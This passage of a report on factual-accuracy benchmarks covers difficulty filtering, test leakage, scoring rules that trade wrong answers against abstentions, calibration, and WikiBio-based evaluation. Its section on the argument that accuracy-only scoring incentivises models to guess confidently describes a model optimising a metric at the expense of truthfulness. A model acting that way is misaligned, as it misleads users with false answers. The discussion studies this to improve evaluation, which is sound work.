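If 2% of the drafts are faulty and the filter keeps all of them but only 40% of the sound ones, faulty drafts make up 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.4) = 4.9% of what remains. A stricter filter that removes more of the sound drafts raises this share further.

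| Sound questions that pass | Faulty share of the finished test |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 16.9% |
| 2% | 50.5% |

In practice, some faulty questions do not survive, because a model may happen to give the expected answer. If only 70% of the faulty questions survive in the second row, the faulty share is 3.4%.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image classifiers. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could count the wrong labels that each filter let through. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of all labels were wrong, compared with 61% of the labels on the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. This filter therefore kept about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images and fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

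The ImageNet-A test shows that the effect is avoidable. It was also built from images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out the clear ones. An annotator who could not see the labels estimated that 10% of them were wrong (with a margin from 5 to 16%), which is no higher than in ImageNet itself. SimpleQA had a similar safeguard, since the second annotator answered each question after it had passed the difficulty filter. Even many wrong labels may barely change a ranking. In ImageNet-Hard, another filtered test, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label. When Guo scored models on these images against the new labels, the ten best moved by at most two places. Guo's percentages apply to photographs, but the formula is the same for text.

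SimpleQA Verified is harder to interpret. Haas and colleagues searched for conflicting sources and removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, compared with the 3% rate in OpenAI's audit. Their earlier steps had favoured questions that models missed, so flawed questions probably made up a larger share of those that remained. But 3% of the original 4,326 questions is only about 130, which is fewer than 145 even if all of them survived the earlier steps, and the removal of restricted sites must have eliminated some. Either Haas and colleagues applied a stricter standard, or the audit's estimate was too low.

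### Tests that select against particular models

Filtering by difficulty also affects comparisons between models. Suppose that models A and B each answer 40% of a large pool of questions correctly, and the test's makers keep every question that A missed and half of those it got right. Of every 100 questions, 80 remain, and A can answer 20 of them, so its score falls to 25%. If B's successes are independent of A's, B still scores 40%. If B instead answers 60% of the questions that A got right and about 27% of the others, its score falls to 35%. The filter lowers the score of the model used for filtering the most, but it also lowers the scores of models with similar knowledge.

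Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to filter questions. When questions shared a source or resembled each other, they preferred one that all three models had missed. For each of 13 models, they also published the difference between its scores on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, using the same grader for both.

| Model | Relation to the filter | Change in points |
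|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Part of it | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Later model from the maker of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Later model from the maker of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite | Later models from the maker of Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.5, −1.4 and −0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Later model from the maker of GPT-4o | −1.0 |
| o3, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-5 | Reasoning models from the maker of GPT-4o | +0.7 to +2.9 |
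| DeepSeek R1 | None | +1.4 |

The two Claude models and GPT-4o, the only filter model among the 13, had the three largest losses. These losses and o4-mini's gain of 2.9 points were the only statistically significant changes. They were large enough to alter the ranking. Claude Opus 4 was 0.4 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on SimpleQA but 5 points behind it on SimpleQA Verified.

The Gemini models fit the pattern less well, since Gemini 2.0 Flash was also part of the filter and its successors' scores barely changed. The mix of topics and answer types changed at the same time, so the filter may not be the only cause. Haas and colleagues could separate the two effects by repeating the cuts but choosing at random within each group of similar questions. Until then, a gap of a few points between a Claude model and an OpenAI reasoning model on SimpleQA Verified is weak evidence about which has more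 factual knowledge.

Using a model to write the questions carries a similar risk. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that because GPT-5 phrased the AA-Omniscience questions, they may favor models from the same family.

### Asking a model to list what it knows

Giordano and Razniewski object to fixed questions in general because of what they call availability bias, which means that a test can only detect knowledge its makers thought to ask about. A model may know a great deal that no question covers, and a high score need not mean that its knowledge is broad. More careful sampling reduces the problem, but the makers still decide what to ask. The alternative is to name an entity and ask the model for everything it knows about it.

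Their test, BeQu, does this for 10,000 randomly drawn Wikipedia subjects. The model returns a list of triples, or an empty list if it does not know the subject. For each subject, the researchers collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages as reference texts. A second model checks the list against these texts and counts how many of the texts' facts the list contains. That count shows how complete the list is, which a set of short questions can't measure.

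GPT-5.4, the top scorer, had support for 67.1% of its statements but covered only 26.4% of the reference facts. No model covered more than 35%. The test also included 100 invented entities, such as a "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 made factual claims about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

However, a model that leaves a fact out of its list may still know it, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can name Furset's birthplace still has to ask for it. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, which the researchers interpret as deliberate caution about people rather than missing knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 17.2% of the reference facts at low reasoning effort and 30.6% at high, mainly because it became more willing to make statements. In a smaller experiment, completeness also fell sharply from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and then recovered in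 later versions.

The method doesn't fully remove its makers' influence. They left out subjects with short articles, fewer than ten statements in Wikidata or ambiguous names, which excluded many obscure entities. The choice of reference texts also affects which statements count as supported. For a sample of 100 entities, 20 web pages contained on average 41% of the information in 200 pages. An unsupported statement may still be true. One model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, which is part of Kolkata, but the retrieved passages mentioned only Kolkata, so the statement counted as unsupported. Across all 20 models, the texts contradicted 7.0% of the statements and neither supported nor contradicted 43.8%. The checking model's verdicts matched people's in 83% of 200 judgments. BeQu reduces one kind of bias, but its verdicts on individual facts are less certain than those of a good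 short-answer test.

### Leakage of questions into training

Test makers usually publish their questions so that others can repeat the test. A developer's software may then collect the questions and answers, by accident or on purpose, as training text for the next model. If a model learns from a leaked copy of EntityQuestions that Furset was born in Askvoll, it can state that fact afterwards. But its score is now a poor guide to whether it knows the facts that the test left out, because the leaked answers cover only the sample and not the population it was drawn from.

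One defence against leakage is to write new questions for each run, as HalluLens does. Another is to keep most questions private, as Jackson and colleagues did when they released only 600 of the original 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions. If a model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage would be a likely cause. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified are entirely public, so they don't allow this comparison.

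Artificial Analysis, the company that runs AA-Omniscience, revised the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones, added new ones, removed all 600 that were already public and published a new public set. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares 86 models' net scores, which reward right answers and penalise wrong ones, on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

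A correlation this high means the public questions rank models in nearly the same order as the private ones. The correlation alone does not rule out leakage, because it would be the same if every model had gained ten points on the public set. The average difference rules out such a general gain, but a few models could still have benefited without changing either number much. If three of the 86 had gained ten points each, the average would have risen by only about 0.35 points.

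The result is further limited because Artificial Analysis made the comparison at the launch of version 1.1, when developers had had little or no opportunity to train on the new public set. In the first version, the company had also chosen the public questions so that models' results on them would match their results on the full set. The figures are therefore good evidence that the public questions are a fair sample of the private ones, but they give almost no information about how much leakage raises scores. To measure that, the company would have to repeat the comparison with models trained well after October 2026 and check whether they score higher on the public questions than on the private ones.

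## Scoring wrong answers and refusals

Once a grader has sorted a model's responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, an evaluator usually combines the three counts into one score. The formula determines how much a wrong answer lowers the score compared with an "I don't know", so changing it can reverse the ranking of two models even if every grade stays the same.

### Six measures from the same grades

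Suppose a model gives c correct answers, i wrong answers and n abstentions on N = c + i + n questions. The table lists common measures based on these counts. Its last two columns apply them to the SimpleQA results from Wei and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 65%.

| Measure | Formula | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 38.2% | 28.9% |
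| Error rate | i / N | 60.8% | 36.1% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | c / (c + i) | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| F-score | 2c / (N + c + i) | 38.4 | 35.0 |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | −22.6 | −7.2 |
| Hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it | i / (N − c) | 98.4% | 50.8% |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy among attempted questions, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

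F = 2 / (N/c + (c + i)/c) = 2c / (N + c + i)

The F-score is a harmonic mean, which is low if either of its two parts is low, so a model can't get a high F-score by answering only a few easy questions.

GPT-4o leads on accuracy and F-score, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads on the other four measures. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-4o attempted about 34 more than Claude, getting 9.3 more right and 24.7 more wrong. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

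Models that behave very differently can also have the same F-score. The next table uses Haas and colleagues' 2025 results on SimpleQA Verified, with the wrong answers and net scores calculated from their figures.

| Model | F-score | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6 | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 7.2 |
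| o3 | 51.9 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.3 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.2 | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | −41.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.6 | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | −5.8 |
| o4-mini | 23.4 | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | −50.5 |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly the same F-score, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. These results are closed-book; with search tools, models get almost every question right.

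### When a guess pays

Plain accuracy gives zero points for both abstentions and wrong answers. If a model's best guess has a probability q of being right, guessing therefore gives it a higher expected score than abstaining whenever q is above zero.

Under the F-score, an extra answer increases c + i by one whether it is right or wrong, and increases c by q on average. The expected new score is

2(c + q) / (N + c + i + 1)

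This is higher than the old score exactly when

q > c / (N + c + i) = F/2

A guess therefore raises a model's expected F-score when its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F-score of 35.0, the threshold was 17.5%. Wei and colleagues point out that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected score. This follows because the F-score can't exceed 100%, but most models would also gain from guesses that are much less likely to be right.

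To close this loophole, Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty p for each wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention. The expected result of a guess is then q − p(1 − q), which is positive when

q > p / (1 + p)

The net score is the case p = 1. Suppose a model's best guess for Arve Furset's birthplace has a 30% chance of being right.

| Scoring rule | A guess pays above | With a 30% chance |
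|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | Answer |
| F-score, currently 35 | 17.5% | Answer |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 33.3% | Decline |
| Penalty of 1 (net score) | 50% | Decline |
| Penalty of 3 | 75% | Decline |
| Penalty of 9 | 90% | Decline |

With a penalty of 9, a model has a positive total score only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right. None of the models that Wei and colleagues tested came close to 90%.

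The remaining measures encourage too much caution if an evaluator uses them alone. A model that answers one question correctly and declines all the others has 100% accuracy among attempted questions. A model that declines everything has error and hallucination rates of zero. These measures are informative only alongside overall accuracy.

### The argument that tests encourage guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this property of accuracy helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently. A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), added an experiment and revised the proposed remedy. The argument has five premises.

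The first premise is that learning to predict text produces errors even if the text contains none. To show this, the researchers compare writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of telling true statements from false ones. In this second task, half of the examples are true statements from the training text and half are errors drawn at random from a set of possible errors. An example counts as true if the model's probability for it exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that

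error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ is the absolute difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as true and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, where 364 is the number of possible errors, so the method classifies every date as false. Half of the examples are true, so the misclassification rate is 50%. With one valid statement and δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

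Like the bound for facts that appear only once in the training text, this bound implies little about a finished model, because later training can make δ large. This is the reason for the second premise, that errors of this kind are avoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would not be very useful.

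The third premise is that influential tests give no credit for abstaining. The researchers examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but companies report several of them when they release models.

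The fourth premise, that abstaining is never the best choice when a test scores answers only as right or wrong, follows from the threshold of zero. The researchers illustrate it with SimpleQA results that OpenAI published for two of its models. GPT-5 Mini answered 22% of questions correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

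For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested both models again, with and without an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

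When both models were told to guess, GPT-5 Mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score without that instruction came from declining more questions, not from having less knowledge. Guessing raised its share of right answers by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, so most of the questions it had declined were ones it would have gotten wrong. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction.

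The fifth premise is that developers use these scores to choose their training data, methods and models. If so, they will tend to reject a method that prevents false answers but lowers accuracy somewhat. The researchers tested a simple method of this kind on SimpleQA. A model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, the software replaces the answer with "I don't know". Each cell below shows the score in points without and then with this check.

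| Model | Accuracy | Net score, penalty not stated | Net score, penalty stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered accuracy and raised the net score for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have a reason to leave the check out.

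Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change. They conclude that adding more specialised hallucination tests won't help much, because scores on the main benchmarks will outweigh them. In 2025 they proposed adding a confidence target to each question, such as an instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident because a mistake loses 3 points. The 2026 version calls any question that states its scoring an "open rubric". The question may state a penalty L for errors or, equivalently, a reward of L/(1 + L) for abstaining. Some school and university entrance exams have long worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

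### Objections to the argument

The premise about developers is the weakest. The experiment shows that a useful check lowers a model's accuracy score, but not that any company rejected such a check for this reason. Accuracy-based tests may put pressure on developers, but some companies have accepted lower accuracy scores. Claude 3 Haiku declined 75% of SimpleQA questions in 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5 Mini although it scored lower on accuracy than o4-mini.

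Another objection is that the experiment supports penalties more than open rubrics. The check raised every net score even when the prompt did not mention a penalty. Stating the penalty raised net scores without the check, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok 4, so the models could adjust their behaviour to some extent. The paper also reports that its method improved accuracy when the prompt told models to guess. But in that condition the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the gain comes from a different method.

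Models may also guess because they can't detect their own errors. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, and each would have done better by declining every question. Poor incentives in training could have caused this overconfidence, but correcting the scores would not show a model which of its answers are false.

Finally, a test with an open rubric differs from ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model trained to be careful whenever a prompt mentions a penalty might still guess when someone simply asks where Furset was born, so evaluators would also need to test questions without stated rules. The researchers also concede that dividing responses into right, wrong and declined is crude, because it ignores how serious an error is and how a response expresses doubt.

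### Calibration

A model can follow a threshold such as 75% only if it can estimate its chance of being right. It is calibrated if these estimates match the results, so that 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Evaluators often summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate

sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

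Suppose a model gives half of its answers with 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and gives the other half with 50% confidence and gets 30% right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 percentage points. With a penalty of 3, the model would answer the questions in the 90% group, because its confidence is above the 75% threshold. But each answer would earn 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average. Such overconfidence can produce negative scores like those of the four models above, even if a model follows the rule exactly.

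Wei and colleagues measured calibration on SimpleQA in two ways. First, they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. Models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but every model's accuracy was well below its stated confidence. Second, they asked each question 100 times and counted how often a model repeated its most common answer. Accuracy rose with this frequency too, and for o1-preview, OpenAI's strongest model in the test, the two were roughly equal. How often a model repeats an answer can therefore be a better guide to accuracy than the percentage it states. In both tests, larger models were better calibrated than their smaller versions.

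Further training may weaken calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. In these charts, the model is well calibrated after the first stage of training but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred responses.

A well-calibrated model can still give many false answers. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, and the largest possible error if they are all right. Calibrated confidence may also be no help in deciding which questions to decline. If a model gets 40% of its answers right and states 40% confidence every time, it is calibrated, but its confidence does not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

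Kalai and colleagues prefer to examine how a model behaves at different stated confidence thresholds, which they call behavioural calibration. Ideally, the model answers a question when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and declines otherwise. In their 2026 experiment, models declined more questions as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but they still declined too few at the higher penalties for wrong answers.

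### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers in its main score. Jackson and colleagues introduced it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. It measures specialist knowledge more broadly than PopQA does, because only some of its questions are about particular entities. For example, one question is about which county contains a farm at issue in an Arkansas court case, while another is about the heating value of coal coke.

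Models answer without tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but doesn't state the size of the penalty. The grader has a fourth category, partially correct, for answers that are accurate but lack the right level of detail, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8. A partially correct answer earns 0 points, like an abstention, and counts among the responses that were not correct.

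Only three of the 36 models in the first evaluation had net scores above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates (wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct) were 64% and 81%. These rates imply that about 39% of all Grok 4's responses and about 49% of GPT-5's were wrong, which gives net scores of about 0 and −10. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first with a net score of 4.8, although its accuracy was lower, at 36%.

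A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Every tested model attempted at least 42% of the questions. But fourth place for a model that provides no information suggests either that the models were very unreliable on these questions or that the penalty was too high. Jackson and colleagues mention a penalty of 0.5 as an alternative. With that penalty, a model that answered every question and got half of them right would score 25 instead of 0.

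Scores have risen considerably since then. Artificial Analysis later listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on the original test, with a net score of 33. Version 1.1 (October 2026) removed easy questions, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon leads the Artificial Analysis page for that version with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Hallucination rates, measured as a share of the responses that were not correct, are lowest for Gemini 4 Argon (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (11%).

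A hallucination rate of 4% does not mean that 4% of the questions received a wrong answer. The definitions imply that

error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

A model with a 4% hallucination rate and 60% accuracy would answer 1.6% of all questions wrongly (0.04 × 40%). With no partially correct answers, about 2.6% of its attempted answers would be wrong (1.6 out of 61.6). The 60% is only an example. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy can't be above about 49%, because it is not among the top three by net score.

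Under the same equation, Gemini 4 Carbon's two published figures imply an accuracy of about 59% and an error rate of about 5%. Claude Fable 5.1, the other leader, answered more questions correctly (68%), but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong, more than four times Gemini's error rate.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 50. Its hallucination rate is 10/60, about 17%. If it then learns the answers to 30 questions it used to decline, it gets 70 right, still gets 10 wrong and declines 20. The rate is now 10/30, about 33%.

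This effect carries over into the Intelligence Index, the overall ranking by Artificial Analysis. *Nature*'s critics of accuracy-based leaderboards would probably welcome the inclusion of AA-Omniscience, which entered the index in version 4.0 as MMLU-Pro left it, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. But the current method does not use the net score. It counts accuracy with a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate with a weight of 5%. Consider a model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, similar to Claude Fable 5.1. Its contribution to the index is

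10 × 0.68 + 5 × (1 − 22/32) = 8.36 points

If it learns the answer to one question it had declined, the contribution becomes

10 × 0.69 + 5 × (1 − 22/31) = 8.35 points

The loss is tiny, but a scoring rule should not penalise a model for replacing an abstention with a correct answer. The net score would instead rise by one point.

### PersonQA and company reports

OpenAI has tested its models with PersonQA, its own set of questions about publicly known facts about people. In its 2025 system card (a report on abilities and risks) for o3 and o4-mini, the company listed an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33% for o3, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. Press reports took this as a sign that newer models hallucinate more, while OpenAI attributed the results to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong.

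The card describes the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated. It doesn't specify what the rate is a share of, and whether o3 or o1 leads depends on this. If the rate is a share of all questions, the net scores are 26 for o3 and 31 for o1, so o1 leads. If it is a share of the responses that were not correct, as in AA-Omniscience, o3 answered about 14% of all questions wrongly and o1 about 8%. The net scores are then about 45 for o3 and 39 for o1, so o3 leads.

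Companies still use different measures. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a net score with a penalty of 1. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 in late 2025 gave plain accuracy for SimpleQA. Readers can't compare such figures without knowing how many questions each model declined.

### Who should set the penalty

Setting a penalty for wrong answers requires judging how much harm they do, which varies with the situation. Kalai and colleagues, for example, contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false statement about how many people a lift can carry. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify how far apart the three are, so any positive penalty is compatible with the ranking.

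If the developer sets the penalty, it can choose one that favours its own model. An independent evaluator has less reason to do so, but must still pick one number for many kinds of use. The choice can decide the ranking. Two models with different error rates have equal scores at the penalty

p = (difference in correct answers) / (difference in wrong answers)

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tie on SimpleQA when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.38, which is the gap between their rates of correct answers divided by the gap between their rates of wrong answers (9.3/24.7). GPT-4o scores higher with a lower penalty, and Claude scores higher with a higher one. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon tie at a penalty of roughly 0.5, so the alternative that Jackson and colleagues mention would reduce Gemini's eight-point lead to a near tie.

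Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by publishing the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers. A hospital could then apply a penalty of 9 and a quiz website a penalty of 0.2 to the same results. But these shares don't show how a model would answer if the prompt stated the higher penalty. To measure that, evaluators have to run the test several times with a different penalty stated in the prompt each time, as Kalai and colleagues propose. They argue that even an arbitrary penalty is fair if the prompt states it.

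All of these rules give an abstention 0 points, although it also has a cost, since the user has to find the answer elsewhere. If that costs s points, answering is worthwhile when

q > (p − s) / (1 + p)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a refusal, the threshold for answering falls from 50% to 40%. For a user who can look up Furset's birthplace in a few seconds, the refusal penalty is near zero, and a refusal is more useful than an uncertain answer. Someone who would have to write to a municipal archive in Norway might prefer an uncertain answer, as long as the model marks it as uncertain.

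## WikiBio and the move to open-ended biographies

Two different biography tests share the name WikiBio. In the older one, a model turns a table of facts about a person into a sentence. In the newer one, GPT-3 received only a name and wrote a passage from memory, and people marked the errors.

### Turning a table into a sentence

In *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016) collected 728,321 English Wikipedia biographies that had an infobox, the table of key facts beside an article. They paired each infobox with the article's first sentence, which served as the reference text. On average, a table has about 20 fields, such as name, birth date and occupation, and a first sentence has about 26 tokens, of which only nine or ten also occur in the table.

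To score a model's sentence, software measures how much of its wording overlaps with the reference text. The best-known overlap score is BLEU, which comes from machine translation:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's tokens that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the corresponding shares for runs of two, three and four tokens. B lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference and is otherwise 1. Researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set, but a single sentence can show its weakness.

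Suppose the reference is the accurate sentence "Frederick Parker-Rhodes (21 November 1914 – 2 March 1987) was an English linguist." One model copies this sentence but changes 1914 to 1941. Another writes "Frederick Parker-Rhodes was an English linguist, born 21 November 1914, who died 2 March 1987." If punctuation marks count as tokens, the scores out of 100 are as follows.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
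|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year of birth | 15/16 | 13/15 | 11/14 | 9/13 | 82 |
| All facts right, different wording | 13/18 | 8/17 | 4/16 | 1/15 | 27 |

BLEU gives a year no more weight than a comma, so a wrong year affects only one token and the few n-grams that contain it. A harmless change of word order can lower the score more because it breaks up most of the longer n-grams.

Lebret and colleagues' best model scored 34.7 on BLEU, compared with 19.8 for a statistical baseline that filled in templates, but some of the generated sentences were badly wrong. Parker-Rhodes's infobox did not directly name his occupation, and a weaker version of the model got his name and dates right but described him as an Australian rules footballer who had played for Carlton. Lebret and colleagues acknowledged that their training treated a wrong nationality as no worse than a wrong article such as "a"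 or "the", and called for a way to measure factual accuracy beyond word overlap.

### When the reference and the table disagree

The real Wikipedia sentence about Parker-Rhodes gave his birth date as 21 March 1914 and his death date as 21 November 1987. His infobox gave different dates, perhaps because an editor had corrected one place but not the other. If the short reference above contained the sentence's wrong dates, a model that copied the right ones from the table would score only about 60, while a model that produced the wrong ones would score 100.

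Extra facts in the reference are a more common problem. For *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019), Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues had three people compare each of 1,100 WikiBio references with its table. In 62% of the references, at least two of the three found something that the table did not support. This figure is rough because the judges agreed only moderately (Fleiss' κ was 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement), in part because they drew different conclusions from the same table.

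One of these references describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. His table lists his dates, his birthplace (Seattle) and his occupation, but no band. A model given only the table can't get the band's name from its input, and it loses points for leaving the band out. It can even gain points by inventing one. A false sentence saying he drummed in "the California band Grateful Dead" had a BLEU score of 79, compared with 71 for the true statement that he was a drummer and 73 for the true and more informative "a drummer from Seattle, Washington".

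Dhingra and colleagues proposed a measure called PARENT that compares the output with the table as well as the reference. A run of words in the output gets full credit if it occurs in the reference. Otherwise it gets partial credit based on how well the table supports it, which in the simplest version is the share of its words that occur anywhere in the table. A second component gives credit for covering the table's contents and ignores parts of the reference that the table does not support. PARENT ranks the three Dahlquist sentences correctly, scoring the false one 76 and the true ones 82 and 84.

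To test the measure, the researchers had people choose the better of two sentences in 8,800 comparisons. The judges had to mark a sentence down for unsupported additions, even true ones. The table gives the correlation between each measure's scores for whole systems and the human scores.

| Measure | Four different kinds of system | 13 settings of one kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, another overlap score | 0.52 | −0.59 |
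| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| PARENT, simplest version | 0.91 | 0.76 |

A developer who used ROUGE to choose among the 13 settings would have tended to pick the worse ones. The correlations are uncertain with so few systems. But the judges also preferred the best system's sentences to the Wikipedia references, which confirms that the references were a poor standard for this task.

On individual pairs of sentences, PARENT still matched human judgments only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its simplest version can also miss facts that are in the wrong place. If a model swaps Parker-Rhodes's dates of birth and death, every word of both dates still occurs in the table, so the dates themselves get full credit for precision.

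### GPT-3's passages about the same people

The second WikiBio test does not give the model a table. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) needed text with known errors to test a method for detecting them. They ranked the people and other subjects in WikiBio's test portion by the length of their Wikipedia text and drew 238 at random from the longest fifth, to avoid very obscure ones. They gave GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) the opening "This is a Wikipedia passage about", followed by the name, and let it continue. The resulting passages contain 1,908 sentences.

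Annotators compared the sentences with the facts and gave each one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Value | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The information is correct | 0 | 516 (27.0%) |
| Minor inaccurate | Related to the subject, but some of the information is wrong | 0.5 | 631 (33.1%) |
| Major inaccurate | Entirely invented and unrelated to the subject | 1 | 761 (39.9%) |

A passage's overall score is the average of its sentence scores. In 32 of the 238 passages, every sentence was a major inaccuracy, as if GPT-3 had described someone else.

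Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and their agreement (Cohen's κ) was 0.595 with three labels and 0.748 when the two kinds of inaccuracy were combined. They agreed fairly well on whether a sentence was accurate, but less on how inaccurate it was. Where they disagreed, the researchers kept the worse label, which makes GPT-3 look slightly less accurate on these sentences than averaging the two labels would. The other sentences had only one annotator. The labels also don't show how much of a sentence is wrong, since one false date among five true details and four false details among five can both count as minor. FActScore avoids this by checking each atomic fact separately.

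### Checking a passage against other samples

SelfCheckGPT, the method that Manakul and colleagues tested on these passages, needs no reference text and no access to the model's internal probabilities. It relies on the randomness of a model's output. A model should repeat a fact it has learned well each time it writes about the subject, while details it makes up should change from one output to the next.

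The researchers first had GPT-3 write the main passage with its randomness turned off. They then drew 20 more passages from the same prompt with randomness turned on, and checked each sentence of the main passage against all 20. They tried five ways of checking:

- measuring how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample
- generating multiple-choice questions from the sentence and answering them with each sample in view
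- counting how often the sentence's rarest word occurs in the samples
- using a small model trained to recognise contradictions
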